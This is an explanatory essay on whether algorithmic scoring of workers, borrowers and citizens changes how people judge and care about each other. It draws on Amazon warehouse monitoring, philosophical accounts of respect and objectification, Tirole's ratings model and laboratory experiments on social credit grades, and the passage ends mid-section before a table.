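# Whether productivity scoring by AI changes how people morally perceive each other

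## What is scored, and what counts as moral regard

Employers, lenders and some governments use software to score people on how fast they work, how likely they are to repay a loan or, in a few places, how well they behave. An algorithmic score is any number, grade or rank that software computes about a person from recorded data. Officially, these scores are for practical decisions, such as whom to train or lend to. Psychologists, sociologists and philosophers have approached the question of whether they also change how people morally perceive each other from several sides, but very few studies have tested it directly. A coworker who learns that someone ranks near the bottom may think her lazy, stop caring what happens to her, or see her no differently.

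Productivity scores are often based on ordinary data, such as the number of boxes a worker packs. At one Amazon warehouse, a manager sent a message to a packer's computer screen saying that she had packed 262.54 boxes an hour between 6 and 11 in the morning, which ranked her 8th of the 63 people in packing roles. The US Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee received a photograph of the message. The committee's majority staff published an investigation of injuries at Amazon in December 2024.

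Who sees a score like the packer's depends on the facility. She and her manager both had hers. Workers told the committee that managers in some facilities post everyone's rates in common areas and rank workers against each other. Other facilities have kiosks where workers can look up their units per hour and, on Thursdays, their percentile among their peers. An observer is anyone who sees a score or works beside the scored person, so the packer's observers might be one manager or everyone on the floor.

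Much of what people call AI scoring is arithmetic on very detailed records, such as calculating boxes per hour, which requires no AI. The software's sophistication affects moral perception only if it changes what observers see or believe.

### Scores for work

Efficiency scores start from events that machines already record. When a warehouse worker scans an item, software logs the time. Her rate is the number of scans per hour, and her "takt time", a term from manufacturing, is the average number of seconds between scans. Gaps count as idle time. Amazon told the committee that "unknown idle time" accrues when a worker is logged on but inactive, or logged off for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason. It said that more than an hour of this in a shift counts as "time off task". Managers can watch both figures during the shift.

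Amazon disputes much of the committee's account. It denies having fixed quotas, and in its published reply it accused the committee of collecting information to "twist it to support a false narrative". The two sides disagree about whether the rates work as quotas and whether speed causes injuries, but they agree that software computes the rates.

*Employee monitoring* (2024), by the French data protection authority CNIL, describes a similar system in Amazon's French warehouses. Amazon turned scans into indicators of each worker's quality, productivity and inactivity, which it used to coach people, move them between tasks and assess them every week. One indicator, the "Stow Machine Gun", flagged any item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the theory that haste causes errors. The scan records could therefore count against a worker for hurrying as well as for pausing.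 According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, supervisors could look up a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items in the last hour and any interruptions.

CNIL ruled three of these indicators illegal and fined the company €32 million. In December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, found the indicators lawful but upheld the objection to storing the data for 31 days, and cut the fine to €15 million, PPC Land reported.

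*Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) defines algorithmic management as delegating managerial tasks, such as assigning, supervising and evaluating work, to software. The term also covers software that helps a human manager direct, monitor or discipline workers. The packer's case is of this mixed kind, because software produced the rate and a manager sent it to her.

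In 2026 another figure spread among software engineers: how much AI they use. AI models process text in tokens, pieces of about four characters each, and a company can count the tokens each employee uses. An employee at Meta built Claudeonomics, a dashboard that tracked the token use of more than 85,000 staff (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). It showed colleagues the top 250 users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". The top user averaged 281 billion tokens in a 30-day period. The employee took the dashboard down two days after the press reported on it. Meta also has an official dashboard for engineers.

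Accounts differ on who was behind KiroRank, Amazon's counterpart. *‘We may be flying blind’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a leaderboard that employees built and Amazon shut down on May 29. The company told Lichtenberg that it was a beta version used by only some employees. A spokesperson quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) said it was never a formal or approved tool. But according to the internal announcement of the closure, quoted in the same article, the project had met its goal of making staff aware of what AI could do. Users earned badges, and employees said that people throughout the company could open the board. These accounts are consistent if employees built KiroRank and the company tolerated or welcomed it for a while.

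It is less clear whether the numbers had consequences for employees. Amazon told staff that token use would not affect performance reviews, but several employees told the *Financial Times* that they worried managers watched it anyway (Roytburg 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). One employee admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated their way up the leaderboard after management told them they were not using AI enough.

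In October, Amazon vice president Terk Terkowitz called token counts a "deeply flawed" gauge of productivity in a memo covered in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). If an engineer's work gains nothing from current AI tools, Terkowitz wrote, that is "a finding, not a failing". Terkowitz seems to be trying to stop people from judging an engineer by a low token count. But Terkowitz also said that usage figures correlate well with useful output, and encouraged managers to compare the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI users on their teams. Low scorers therefore remain visible to their managers, whose opinions affect them most.

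These systems differ greatly in how much they expose low scorers. A board that lists the top 250 people out of 85,000 doesn't expose any, since an engineer missing from it could be 251st or last. A full ranking on a warehouse wall names everyone. This evidence doesn't establish what colleagues came to think of the people who were scored, because the committee was investigating injuries and the reporters were mostly interested in gaming of the scores and wasted computing.

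### Scores for credit and conduct

Credit scores predict repayment. FICO, the company behind the best-known American score, computes it from the files that credit bureaus keep on borrowers. Payment history makes up about 35 percent of the score, the amount owed 30 percent and the length of the credit history 15 percent. New applications and the mix of loans make up the rest. Scores usually range from 300 to 850. Lenders see the score, the borrower can see it, and landlords often ask for it. American employers may read a version of the credit report without the score if the applicant gives permission. Coworkers and friends normally see neither, but peer-to-peer lending sites have shown borrowers' credit grades to private individuals considering funding their loans.

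A credit score is closer to a moral claim than a packing rate is, because people ordinarily admire someone who keeps a promise to repay. A missed payment looks like a broken promise even when a hospital bill caused it.

Social scoring means rating people on their general conduct or standing, with consequences for how others treat them. The rating may draw on fines, court judgments, complaints or volunteer work, and may take the form of points, a grade or a place on a blacklist. Its audience ranges from a single official to anyone who reads a published list. China's social credit system is the usual example, although it is a mix of lists and local pilots rather than one national score. Ride-hailing apps do something similar but milder. Drivers and passengers rate each other out of five stars, and software shows each the other's average before the ride.

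People are more likely to judge the whole person by a conduct score than by a narrower measure such as a packing rate, and an authority can apply a conduct score in settings unrelated to the original behavior. For roughly this reason, the European Union's AI Act bans social scoring that leads to harmful treatment in unrelated contexts, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did.

### What moral regard includes

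Moral regard covers how an observer judges a person's character, perceives her mind and treats her, and how much the observer cares about her interests. A study usually measures one or two of these, but readers can easily describe the result as if it covered all four.

Suppose a packer ranks 60th of 63 for productivity. A coworker who concludes that she is slow has judged her skill. If he concludes that she is lazy or cheating the team, he has made a character judgment, which concerns whether someone is good, honest or trustworthy. Moral concern is the weight he gives to her interests, such as being free of wrist pain, whatever her character or performance. Mind attribution is how capable he believes she is of thinking, planning and feeling. Psychologists often divide it into agency, which covers planning and self-control, and experience, which covers pain, fear and pleasure. Treatment is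 what he does, such as helping her clear a jammed machine or reporting her to the manager.

Esteem for a worker and concern for her welfare can change separately. A supervisor may think a worker is lazy and still call an ambulance for her without hesitating. He may also admire the fastest packer in the building and call her a machine as praise, without considering whether she is in pain. High scorers can therefore lose moral regard too, which a study of only low scorers would miss.

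Dehumanization means seeing or treating someone as less than fully human. Psychologists dispute whether the questionnaires they use to study it measure moral regard. Objectification means seeing or treating someone as a tool for a purpose. The two overlap, since seeing someone only as a tool means seeing them as less than a person. But a manager can plan a shift as if packers were interchangeable and still know that they get tired.

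Deciding whether a change in regard is also a wrong requires a further distinction, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in the 1977 article *Two Kinds of Respect*. Appraisal respect is esteem that someone earns by merit, and it comes in degrees. Recognition respect means giving proper weight, when deciding what to do, to the fact that someone is a person. People owe it to everyone, whatever their merit, so working faster does not earn anyone more of it.

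A warehouse picker selects items for orders. An observer who thinks a slow picker is bad at the job withholds appraisal respect, and may be right to. If the observer stops caring whether the picker gets hurt, he withdraws recognition respect, which slowness does not justify. Injury is a real risk in warehouses. Amazon's recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, according to the Senate HELP Committee's calculation from the company's filings.

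Darwall adds that appraisal respect must rest on qualities that depend in some way on character, such as effort or care, and not on qualities like height. A rate measures output, whatever the cause. One Amazon worker told the committee that stretching, using the restroom and dealing with a faulty machine all counted against his average time between scans. An observer who infers diligence directly from that average has misread the evidence, whether or not they have also made a moral error.

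Character judgment belongs mostly with appraisal, and moral concern with recognition. Treatment can express either. A manager who gives the faster picker a bonus acts on appraisal, while one who ignores the slower picker's injury fails in recognition. Mind attribution is a belief rather than a form of respect, but it is hard to see how anyone could give proper weight to a person's pain without believing that the person feels it. The worrying result would therefore be a loss of concern for low scorers. A lower opinion of their work is not a sign of moral damage, since performance scores exist to produce such opinions.

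### Which comparison a study makes

The claim that scoring changes moral regard can rest on any of three comparisons, and later sections name the one that each study makes.

A researcher can compare the effects of low and high scores, for instance by describing one worker who ranks 8th of 63 and another who ranks 60th, and asking observers about each. A difference in their answers would suggest that the score affects their moral judgments. But it would not show that scoring had made anyone worse off, because both workers have scores, and coworkers may notice who is slow without any ranking.

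To measure the effect of scoring itself, researchers have to compare it with no scoring, for example by comparing a warehouse that posts workers' productivity rates with a similar one that does not. Workers in the first warehouse see other people's rates and also have their own rates posted, and either could affect how they regard their coworkers.

The difference in concern shown to high and low scorers does not measure the effect of scoring, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose observers rate their concern for coworkers from 1 to 7, and the average without scores is 5. After a manager posts a ranking, concern rises to 6 for the top half and falls to 4 for the bottom half. The gap is 2 points, but the average is still 5. If concern instead falls to 4 for both halves, the gap is zero, but the average has dropped by a point. A researcher who compared only high scorers with low scorers would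 report a large effect in the first case and none in the second, where the overall loss of concern is greater.

Whether scoring by an algorithm has a different effect from scoring by a human is a separate question. Supervisors ranked workers long before anyone carried a scanner. If observers react in the same way when a supervisor with a clipboard ranks the packer 60th, the ranking explains the reaction and the software adds nothing. An experiment can hold the score constant and vary only who or what produced it. Workplaces rarely allow this test, because software also changes how much scoring is done. CNIL treated scanner monitoring as different from traditional methods because it was exhaustive and permanent. A company that replaces the clipboard with scanners changes the scorer, the amount of detail and often the audience at once.

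## Why a score might or might not change moral regard

A packing rate reduces a worker's shift to one number. In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens called this kind of conversion commensuration, which means measuring different qualities on a common scale so that people can compare them as amounts. One packer trains newcomers, another takes the awkward boxes, and a third works fast and alone. A ranking by boxes per hour shows only how fast each of them packs. It makes them easy to compare because it leaves out most of what an observer might have known about them.

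Whether a ranking harms moral regard depends on what observers would otherwise have relied on. Coworkers will probably judge a packer too harshly if the ranking makes them overlook that her machine kept jamming, but more fairly if it replaces a prejudice about her accent. Much of the disagreement about scoring is over which happens more often. None of the theorists wrote mainly about AI productivity scores, so applying their arguments to packers extends them beyond their main subject.

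### From a low score to a bad character

Some sociologists expect people to read scores as moral judgments. Fourcade and Healy (2017), in *Seeing like a market*, argue that scores seem to record only behavior, and that people assume behavior comes from choice, so a person's score looks earned. If one borrower misses a payment through bad luck and another has a parent who covers the bill, their scores diverge, and the first borrower looks foolish while the second looks wise. Employers and landlords already use credit reports to judge whether an applicant is trustworthy.

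The argument depends on observers assuming that the scored person had a choice, but the article doesn't test whether they do. Fourcade and Healy are open about this, following their conclusion with "Or so we claim" and describing what exists so far as "fragments, shreds and patches of a possible future".

In *The Moralization of Effort* (2023), Jared Celniker and colleagues reported experiments in which people judged someone who worked harder to be more moral, even when the extra effort produced nothing of value. This applies to the packer who ranks 60th of 63 only if her coworkers take her low box count as a sign of little effort. A packer with a bad wrist may be trying harder than anyone else in the building, and the finding suggests that coworkers who knew this would think her more moral. It also suggests that they would give little moral credit to someone who packs fast without trying.

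These two accounts predict different reactions when observers learn why a score is low. If people moralize effort, telling them about the jammed machine should restore their opinion of the packer. If the number itself makes her position look deserved, the explanation should help less. An experimenter could test this by showing everyone the same low rate and telling only half of them the reason. Neither account implies that observers will stop caring whether she gets hurt, which would be a failure of what Darwall calls recognition respect.

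### Workers as tools

A loss of concern is closer to what philosophers mean by objectification. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, lists seven ways of treating a person as a thing:

- using her as a tool (instrumentality)
- denying that she can direct her own life
- treating her as inert
- treating her as interchangeable with other people or things (fungibility)
- treating her as something it is permissible to break
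- treating her as property
- ignoring her feelings and experience

These often occur together, but most of them don't entail the others. The essay is mostly about sex, but Nussbaum also applies the list to Marx's account of factory workers, in which employers use workers as tools, swap them for each other or for machines, and care little about how they feel. Employers don't treat workers as inert, though, because they pay them to be active.

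A productivity score fits instrumentality because it measures how useful a packer is to the warehouse. Interchangeability fits less well. Another worker or a machine could supply the same boxes per hour, but a ranking also distinguishes individuals. A manager who knows who is 8th and who is 60th doesn't think of them as equivalent. On this criterion, a staffing plan that lists only "63 packers" objectifies them more than the ranking does. Seeing people as interchangeable also doesn't by itself rule out valuing them. Nussbaum points out that a person can treasure each piece in a set of silver cutlery and still regard the pieces as exchangeable.

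Using another person can be harmless. Nussbaum's example is resting one's head on a lover's stomach as if it were a pillow, which is fine if he doesn't mind and is generally more than a pillow in the relationship. It becomes a problem when someone treats another person merely or primarily as an instrument. All employers use their workers for some purpose, so the worry about scores has to be that they make this use all or most of the relationship.

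Nussbaum argues that once a slave owner regards someone as a mere tool, it becomes very easy to stop asking what that person feels or wants. She means this as a claim about psychology, not logic, so researchers can test it. If she is right, observers who concentrate on someone's usefulness should pay less attention to that person's pain. The tendency may be much weaker in a warehouse, where an employer controls far less of a worker's life than a slave owner would. The opposite could also happen because, as Nussbaum notes, using a tool well can require attention to its experiences, if it has any. A manager who wants high packing rates all week has a selfish reason to notice that the packers are exhausted.

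### When the measure replaces the value

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes what metrics do to the people who use them. Value capture occurs when someone with rich or still-forming values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, and that version, unaltered, comes to dominate her reasoning. "The simplified version takes over", Nguyen said in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). For example, a couple on vacation in Europe with one of Nguyen's relatives skipped the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their fitness trackers.

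Nguyen's main evidence comes from a study of American law schools by Espeland and another sociologist, Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants often chose between different missions, such as corporate law or social activism. Afterwards, most wanted the highest-ranked school that would take them. The schools changed too, but Nguyen doesn't call this capture, because administrators had to chase the ranking or lose donations and applicants, whatever they privately valued. He uses the term only for people who care about the ranking for its own sake, as many applicants seemed to.

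This work is about how people choose their own goals, but it would bear on moral regard if metrics also changed an observer's idea of a good colleague. A manager might start out valuing patience with newcomers and honesty about mistakes, and end up valuing boxes per hour, perhaps without noticing the change. In what Nguyen calls application capture, a person still describes her values in the old words but uses the metric to apply them. The manager would sincerely tell a researcher that she values kindness, then name the three fastest packers when asked who the good colleagues are. A survey of stated values would miss this, so researchers would have to look at whom she praises, helps and defends.

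People can also use a metric without making it their goal. Someone might count steps for a few months, ask whether she feels healthier, and drop the tracker if she doesn't. She is using the step count as a proxy for her health, and Nguyen has no objection to that. Terkowitz's memo to Amazon managers reads like an attempt to keep token counts as a proxy too.

In *AI recruitment algorithms and the dehumanization problem*, the philosophers Fritts and Cabrera (2021) apply Nguyen's earlier work on Twitter to hiring. They start from a survey of 484 human resources professionals, whose most common ethical worry about AI recruitment was that it would "dehumanize" hiring. They take this to mean removing the human presence from the process. They say nobody comes to see applicants as subhuman, so their conclusion is not about dehumanization as psychologists study it.

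Fritts and Cabrera argue that employers and applicants have a real relationship, with its own norms about how to behave and what to disclose. Human recruiters bring to it values that are complicated and hard to weigh against each other. An algorithm has to weigh them exactly, using priorities that a programmer gave it. Fritts and Cabrera call these artificial values. They conclude that replacing the recruiter's values with artificial ones removes something characteristic of how people appreciate each other, which may damage the relationship.

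The last step of Fritts and Cabrera's argument is the weakest. It rests on an imagined ballet dancer who learns that software will judge her audition because the judges are going home. She feels cut up into bits of data and suspects that even success would be hollow. Some applicants probably would feel that way, but Fritts and Cabrera offer no data on how many, or on whether the feeling lasts once they have the job. The example also concerns how the dancer feels, which is separate from how the company's directors and other dancers will regard her after she joins. And the argument doesn't seem specific to AI, since a human panel filling in a points sheet from head office would also be applying clear priorities that somebody else had set.

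Fritts and Cabrera acknowledge that human judgment has its own drawback, because the capacity to be moved by a person also makes room for prejudice. In a second version of the story, the dancer moves one panel to tears. Another panel, which recently had a bad experience with someone who looked a bit like her, is not moved by the same performance.

### Why a score might improve moral regard

People who favor scoring can cite that second panel. Fourcade and Healy recount that American lenders adopted modern credit scoring partly because federal rules in the 1970s barred them from considering race, sex or marital status. Lenders turned from stereotypes to records of what each person had borrowed and saved. A packing rate could also replace stereotypes with individual records, on a smaller scale. A supervisor who assumes that older women are slow may reconsider when he sees one ranked 8th of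 63.

Individual scores can reduce prejudice only if they don't reproduce it. *Classification Situations*, by the sociologists Fourcade and Healy, describes the scored credit market as having leveled some differences between people while creating new ones. When one of the two tried to buy gas in a poor neighborhood of Oakland, the card company declined the transaction, and the clerk blamed the station's location. The card worked a few minutes later in Berkeley. In a workplace, the test is whether observers have higher regard for members of a stereotyped group when they can see individual scores.

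Reputation theory supplies another argument for scoring. Strangers have no way of knowing whom to trust, and an accurate record of past conduct lets them cooperate with people who have behaved well. It also gives everyone a reason to behave well. On this view, the record is meant to change how people judge each other's character, and it does damage only if it is wrong or observers read too much into it. The theory also implies that scores should matter most between strangers. Coworkers who have packed side by side for ten years already know who is reliable, so they should learn little from a posted score.

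### Tirole's model of public ratings

The economist Jean Tirole (2020), in *Digital Dystopia*, turns these ideas into a model, which he calls an exercise in "(social) science fiction". In the model, a person meets other people and either helps them or doesn't. Helping costs her *c* and gives the other person a benefit *e*. Her altruism, *v*, lies between 0 and 1, and only she knows it. She gets a satisfaction of *ve* from helping, and she also wants other people to believe that she is altruistic. Her payoff is:

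payoff = (*ve* − *c*) × *a* + *μ* × (partners' estimate of *v*) + *ν* × (strangers' estimate of *v*)

Here *a* is 1 if she helps and 0 if she doesn't, *μ* is how much she cares about her current partners' opinions, and *ν* is how much she cares about the opinions of strangers she will meet later. Those estimates are character judgments, so the model applies directly to one part of moral regard.

Without a public rating, strangers know nothing about her, and a partner notices what she did only with probability *α*. People help if their altruism is above a cutoff, *k*, which satisfies:

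*ke* − *c* + *μαΔ* = 0

*Δ* is the reward in reputation: the average altruism of people who help, minus the average for people who don't. A public rating shows her conduct to everyone. Partners no longer miss it, and strangers' opinions come into play:

*ke* − *c* + (*μ* + *ν*)*Δ* = 0

She now has more reputation at stake, so the cutoff falls and more people help.

In an example with invented numbers, altruism is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so *Δ* equals one half. Helping has a cost of 0.8 and a benefit of 1, *μ* and *ν* are 0.4 each, and partners notice half the time. The rating lowers the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.4, which raises the share of people who help from 30 to 60 percent.

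But helpers get less credit than before. Their average altruism drops from 0.85 to 0.70 because people with weaker motives have joined them. The average for those who don't help also drops, from 0.35 to 0.20, because only the least altruistic still refuse. Tirole connects the loss of credit to AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that under intrusive monitoring, an act of kindness turns into score maximization and the recipient sees it that way. Average esteem across the whole population stays at 0.5 because the model's observers always draw correct inferences, so a rating in this model can redistribute esteem but never lower the total.

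Tirole's more troubling prediction is that a rating covering only part of life makes people behave better in the rated part, and worse elsewhere, than they would if it covered everything or nothing. To isolate the effect, he assumes that partners always notice how someone treats them. A rated act improves a person's image with everybody, including people who deal with her only in unrated settings. An unrated act impresses only the partner who sees it, and that partner has already learned a good deal about her from her rating.

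If the numbers stay the same but she cares only about current partners, 40 percent of people help when the rating covers all of their activities or none. When it covers half, 54 percent help in the rated half and 31 percent in the other. Extending it to four-fifths of activities lowers these figures to 44 and 29 percent. A good rating then takes more effort to earn, so fewer people try. It is also better evidence of altruism, so helping in unrated activities adds less to that evidence.

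In a warehouse, this would mean that packers keep their rates up and stop helping each other with jammed machines. A packing rate doesn't record kindness, so it works like Tirole's rating only if coworkers see fast packing as doing one's share. Altruism is also fixed in Tirole's model, so people in it neglect unrated duties because those duties earn them less reputation, not because they have come to care less about anyone. Nguyen's argument would imply similar neglect, but because the metric has changed what people value. Taking the ranking down would help to separate the two explanations. Packers who were only responding to incentives should start helping again at once, while packers whose values the ranking had changed should still neglect it.

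Another of Tirole's results qualifies the case for publicity. In a small team, everyone may already know how generous a person is overall and wonder only whom she favors. Publishing her conduct then leads her to help less, because she can no longer let each colleague believe he is one of her favorites.

The other result concerns a government that mixes political obedience into its ratings. A low rating is then weaker evidence of bad character, since the person may only have refused to obey, and sensible observers take this into account. They should do the same with a packing rate if they know it partly reflects faulty equipment. A mixed rating also has much less influence over people in lasting relationships, who have their own information about each other.

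The table gives each argument's prediction for a scored workplace, with a finding that would count against it.

| Theory | Predicted effect | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commensuration | Observers rely on the number and overlook qualities it leaves out | They weigh unmeasured qualities as much as they did before |
| Classification and desert | A low score looks deserved, even when luck caused it | Observers readily discount scores that reflect bad luck |
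| Moralization of effort | Low output lowers character judgments if it looks like low effort | Equally harsh judgments of slow workers known to be trying hard |
| Objectification | Attention to usefulness reduces concern for feelings | Observers who focus on output notice pain as readily as others do |
| Value capture | The score becomes the working standard of a good colleague | People drop the score when it misleads them |
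| Hiring argument | Algorithmic selection weakens the bond between worker and employer | Workers chosen by software and by people report equally good relationships |
| Reputation theory | Accurate scores increase trust, mostly between strangers | Strangers trust each other no more when they can see accurate records |
| Displaced prejudice | Individual scores raise regard for stereotyped groups | Group gaps in regard stay the same or widen once scores are visible |
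| Tirole's model | People behave better where they are rated and worse elsewhere | Unrated helping holds steady or rises after partial rating begins |

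## Experiments in which people see each other's scores

Laboratory games provide the most direct evidence on whether visible scores change how people treat each other. A researcher can show one group of strangers each other's scores, hide them from another group, and compare how much money the players in each group transfer to each other. The scores in these experiments represent social standing or trustworthiness, not productivity, so applying the results to packers requires assuming that productivity scores have similar effects.

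The behavioral scientist Alexander Genevsky (2025), in *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, ran three such experiments. Participants answered questions about their education, work, finances, social status and moral behavior, and then received a social credit score of A, B or C, which they believed was based on their answers. The questions drew answers from the middle of the scale so that any score would be believable. Genevsky assigned the scores at random, so people with an A were no better on average than people with a C, and any difference in how others treated them was caused by the score.

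### A shared pot

The first experiment used a public goods game, which measures how much people will give up for a group. Four players each have 50 cents and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter triples the pot and splits it equally among all four, including any who contributed nothing. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with $1.50. A player who keeps her 50 cents while the other three contribute all of theirs ends up with about $1.63. Each cent a player contributes returns three-quarters of a cent to every player, so she loses money by contributing, but the others gain.

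Genevsky analyzed data from 1,116 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They played each round with new partners and didn't learn any results until the end. One group saw everyone's grades from the start, including their own. The other group first played without grades and then with them.

In the group that did both, average contributions fell by 1.83 when the grades appeared. Genevsky doesn't state the unit, but it is presumably cents, since each player had 50 cents. That would make the drop less than 4 percent of each player's money. The share of players who gave nothing hardly changed, so people gave less but kept contributing.

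The partners' grades mattered much more. Genevsky counted an A as 3 points, a B as 2 and a C as 1, added up the three partners' points, and found that contributions fell by 2.92 cents for every point lost. Players therefore gave about 17.5 cents more to a group of three As (nine points) than to a group of three Cs (three points). That difference is over a third of the stake and almost ten times the average loss. Compared with rounds without grades, each player gave roughly 7 cents more to a group of three As and roughly 11 cents less to a group of three Cs. Scoring mostly shifted contributions from Cs to As, with a small drop overall.

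Players also contributed about 2 cents less for each step up in their own grade, and those with As reacted most strongly to a partner's low grade. They got their As by luck, so the grade itself must have made them less generous. Workers who look at a posted ranking are usually on it themselves, so if this result carries over, the packers at the top may do the least for those at the bottom.

### An exchange between two people

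The second experiment, with 773 students, used a trust game. One player, the sender, has ten credits and decides how many to pass to a stranger, the receiver. The experimenter triples whatever the sender passes. The receiver then chooses how much, if any, to give back. If the sender passes 6 credits, the receiver gets 18, and if the receiver returns 9, the sender finishes with 13. Economists use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness. Students cared about the credits because they could use them to get out of a tedious task.

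Senders gave 0.17 fewer credits on average when they could see grades, less than 2 percent of the ten they had. As in the first experiment, they gave far more to partners with an A than to partners with a C, and senders who had an A themselves penalized low-graded partners the most.

The amounts receivers returned are better evidence of moral regard than the amounts senders passed. A sender may pass little to someone graded C just because they expect to lose the credits. The receiver faces no such risk, because the sender has already sent the credits and the next round brings a new partner. Yet for the same amount sent, receivers returned 0.38 credits less for each step down in the sender's grade, so a C got back about three-quarters of a credit less than an A. Receivers may have thought that a C deserved less, or they may have cared less about how a C fared, and the game can't separate the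 two. Receivers always saw the sender's grade, so it is also unclear whether they returned less to Cs or more to As than they would have without grades.

### The order of the rounds

Both average losses come from comparing the same people with and without grades, and the rounds without grades always came first. Boredom or growing suspicion could also lower contributions by a few percent as a session goes on. Behavior in these games does change over repeated rounds. *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) cites earlier work in which trust and repayment both rose until trust dropped suddenly near the end. Genevsky's participants met a new partner every round, so they had less to learn from, but they could still get tired.

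In the public goods game, Genevsky could rule out order effects. Participants were randomly assigned to start with or without grades, so Genevsky also compared the two groups on their first set of rounds alone, when neither had played before. Genevsky reports the same findings from this comparison, with the figures in an appendix. The fall in cooperation therefore looks like a real effect of the scored setting, though its size in this cleaner comparison matters more than the 1.83 in the main text. The comparison also combines two changes, since people in the scored rounds saw their own grade as well as their partners'.

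The trust game has no such check. All 773 students played one round as sender without grades and then six with them. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as 0.17 credits about one time in fifty, but the comparison depends on how people behaved in a single opening round, so it only weakly supports the claim in the paper's title that scores reduce trust. The evidence for differences between A and C partners is much stronger, because students met those partners in random order.

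### Rating a good person

In the third experiment, 557 students saw the grade of each player from earlier public goods rounds and how much the player had given, from $0 to $10. They rated the player on seven-point scales for nine qualities, including trustworthiness, warmth, competence and being a good person. Each student rated 33 players, covering every combination of grade and amount. The students believed their ratings would help decide whom they played with later.

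The "good person" scale is a character judgment in its plainest form. Genevsky's estimates for it amount to this equation:

rating = 2.438 + 0.222 × amount given + 0.338 × grade + 0.025 × amount given × grade

The last term lets a dollar count for more when the giver has a higher grade. Genevsky doesn't state how the grades were coded in this experiment. If A is 3 and C is 1, as in the first one, an A who gave $5 gets:

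2.438 + 1.110 + 1.014 + 0.375 = 4.94

A C who gave the same $5 gets 4.01. To draw level with the A, the C would have to give about $8.75.

| Amount given | Rating of an A | Rating of a C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| $5 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| $10 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 1.2 |

Genevsky may have centered the grades, with A as 1, B as 0 and C as −1, instead of coding them as 3, 2 and 1. That seems possible because the 3-2-1 coding predicts an authenticity rating of 8.6 out of 7 for a participant graded A who gave everything. With centered grades, the gaps in the table stay the same, but a participant graded C has to give about $9.70 to catch up.

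Students also rated people with an A as warmer and more competent than people with a C who had given the same amount. Genevsky interprets this as bias spreading to qualities that the score didn't cover. That interpretation goes too far for competence, because the questionnaire behind the grades asked about education and professional experience.

This experiment had no condition without grades, so it can't establish whether grading lowered people's opinion of each other overall.

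### Whether a low grade sticks

Genevsky concludes that low scores give people a negative view of someone that is hard to change, even when that person's conduct contradicts it. The Rotterdam School of Management, where Genevsky works, made the stronger claim in January 2026 that scores become shortcuts that "override direct experience".

The estimates don't support the stronger version of the claim. Giving $10 instead of $0 raised a C player's rating as a good person by about 2.5 points, or by 2.0 if the grades are centered. Having an A instead of a C added at most 1.2 points. Across the full range, what players gave affected their ratings about twice as much as their grades did. A C player who gave everything was rated higher than an A player who gave half. The pattern for trustworthiness was much the same.

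Players with a C still get roughly a sixth less credit than players with an A for the same generosity. Each extra dollar given raises a C player's rating by about 0.25 points and an A player's by 0.30, so the gap between their ratings grows as both give more. Students may have suspected the motives of generous C players. Part of the pattern could also come from the rating scale, since players who gave nothing already had low ratings and a bad grade couldn't lower them much further.

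The discount also may not be a mistake. The students knew two things about each player: what she gave in one round, and a grade that supposedly reflected her finances and moral behavior over years. Someone who takes the grade seriously has good reason to keep considering it after a single generous round. Only Genevsky knew that the grades were worthless. The experiment shows that people will act on an official grade if nobody tells them it is meaningless, which is worrying in itself. To test whether they keep relying on a grade they have reason to doubt, a researcher would have to tell some of them that the grades are random, or let them watch the same C-graded player be generous thirty times.

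Longer contact seems to shrink the effect of a label. *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* reports an experiment in which about 700 people played 20 rounds of a game with a counterpart who had a good, bad or unknown reputation. In the first round, only the reputation affected how much they cooperated. Over the whole game, its effect was small. With other factors set aside, it accounted for 1.6 percent of the variation in cooperation, compared with 18.3 percent for whether the counterpart actually played generously. Packers who have worked on the same line for years have had much more contact than these players, so a label may affect them less.

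### Grades that players earned

In *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2024) used scores that depended on what people did. They analyzed data from 148 participants in Munich, mostly university students, who played a trust game in groups of four. In each round, the researchers paired group members at random and doubled whatever the sender passed on. Each round had a 95 percent chance of being followed by another.

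Everyone started with 1,000 points and a standing of A. Receivers lost points if they returned too little to leave both players with equal earnings. A receiver who got 20 units and returned nothing lost 38 points. A receiver's standing dropped toward E as their points fell. Senders could look up the receiver's standing before deciding how much to send.

The experiment had three conditions. In the baseline, 47 people had no scores and received only reminders to treat each other fairly. In the opaque condition, 50 people knew their own letter score but not the points behind it. In the transparent condition, 51 people also saw their points and the range of points for each letter. Senders could look up other people's letters in both scored conditions, so transparency here means understanding the score.

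| Average result | No scores | Opaque scores | Transparent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount sent, out of 10 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 7.92 |
| Share returned | 52% | 59% | 67% |
| Earnings per round | 13.14 | 13.42 | 14.95 |
| Range of earnings within a group | 3.97 | 1.84 | 1.26 |

With transparent scores, people trusted each other more, returned more and earned more, and the groups were more equal. With opaque scores, they returned more than people without scores but trusted each other no more. This fits poorly with the simple version of reputation theory, in which an accurate public record is enough to build trust, because senders apparently also needed to understand what the letter recorded. However, the fairness reminders may have raised trust in the baseline groups, leaving less room for scores to raise it further. The sample was also effectively smaller than the number of players, because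 they were in 39 groups and players within a group influenced each other.

In both scored conditions, senders who had looked up their partner's standing sent less to partners with a low standing than to partners with an A. The next table gives the estimated drops.

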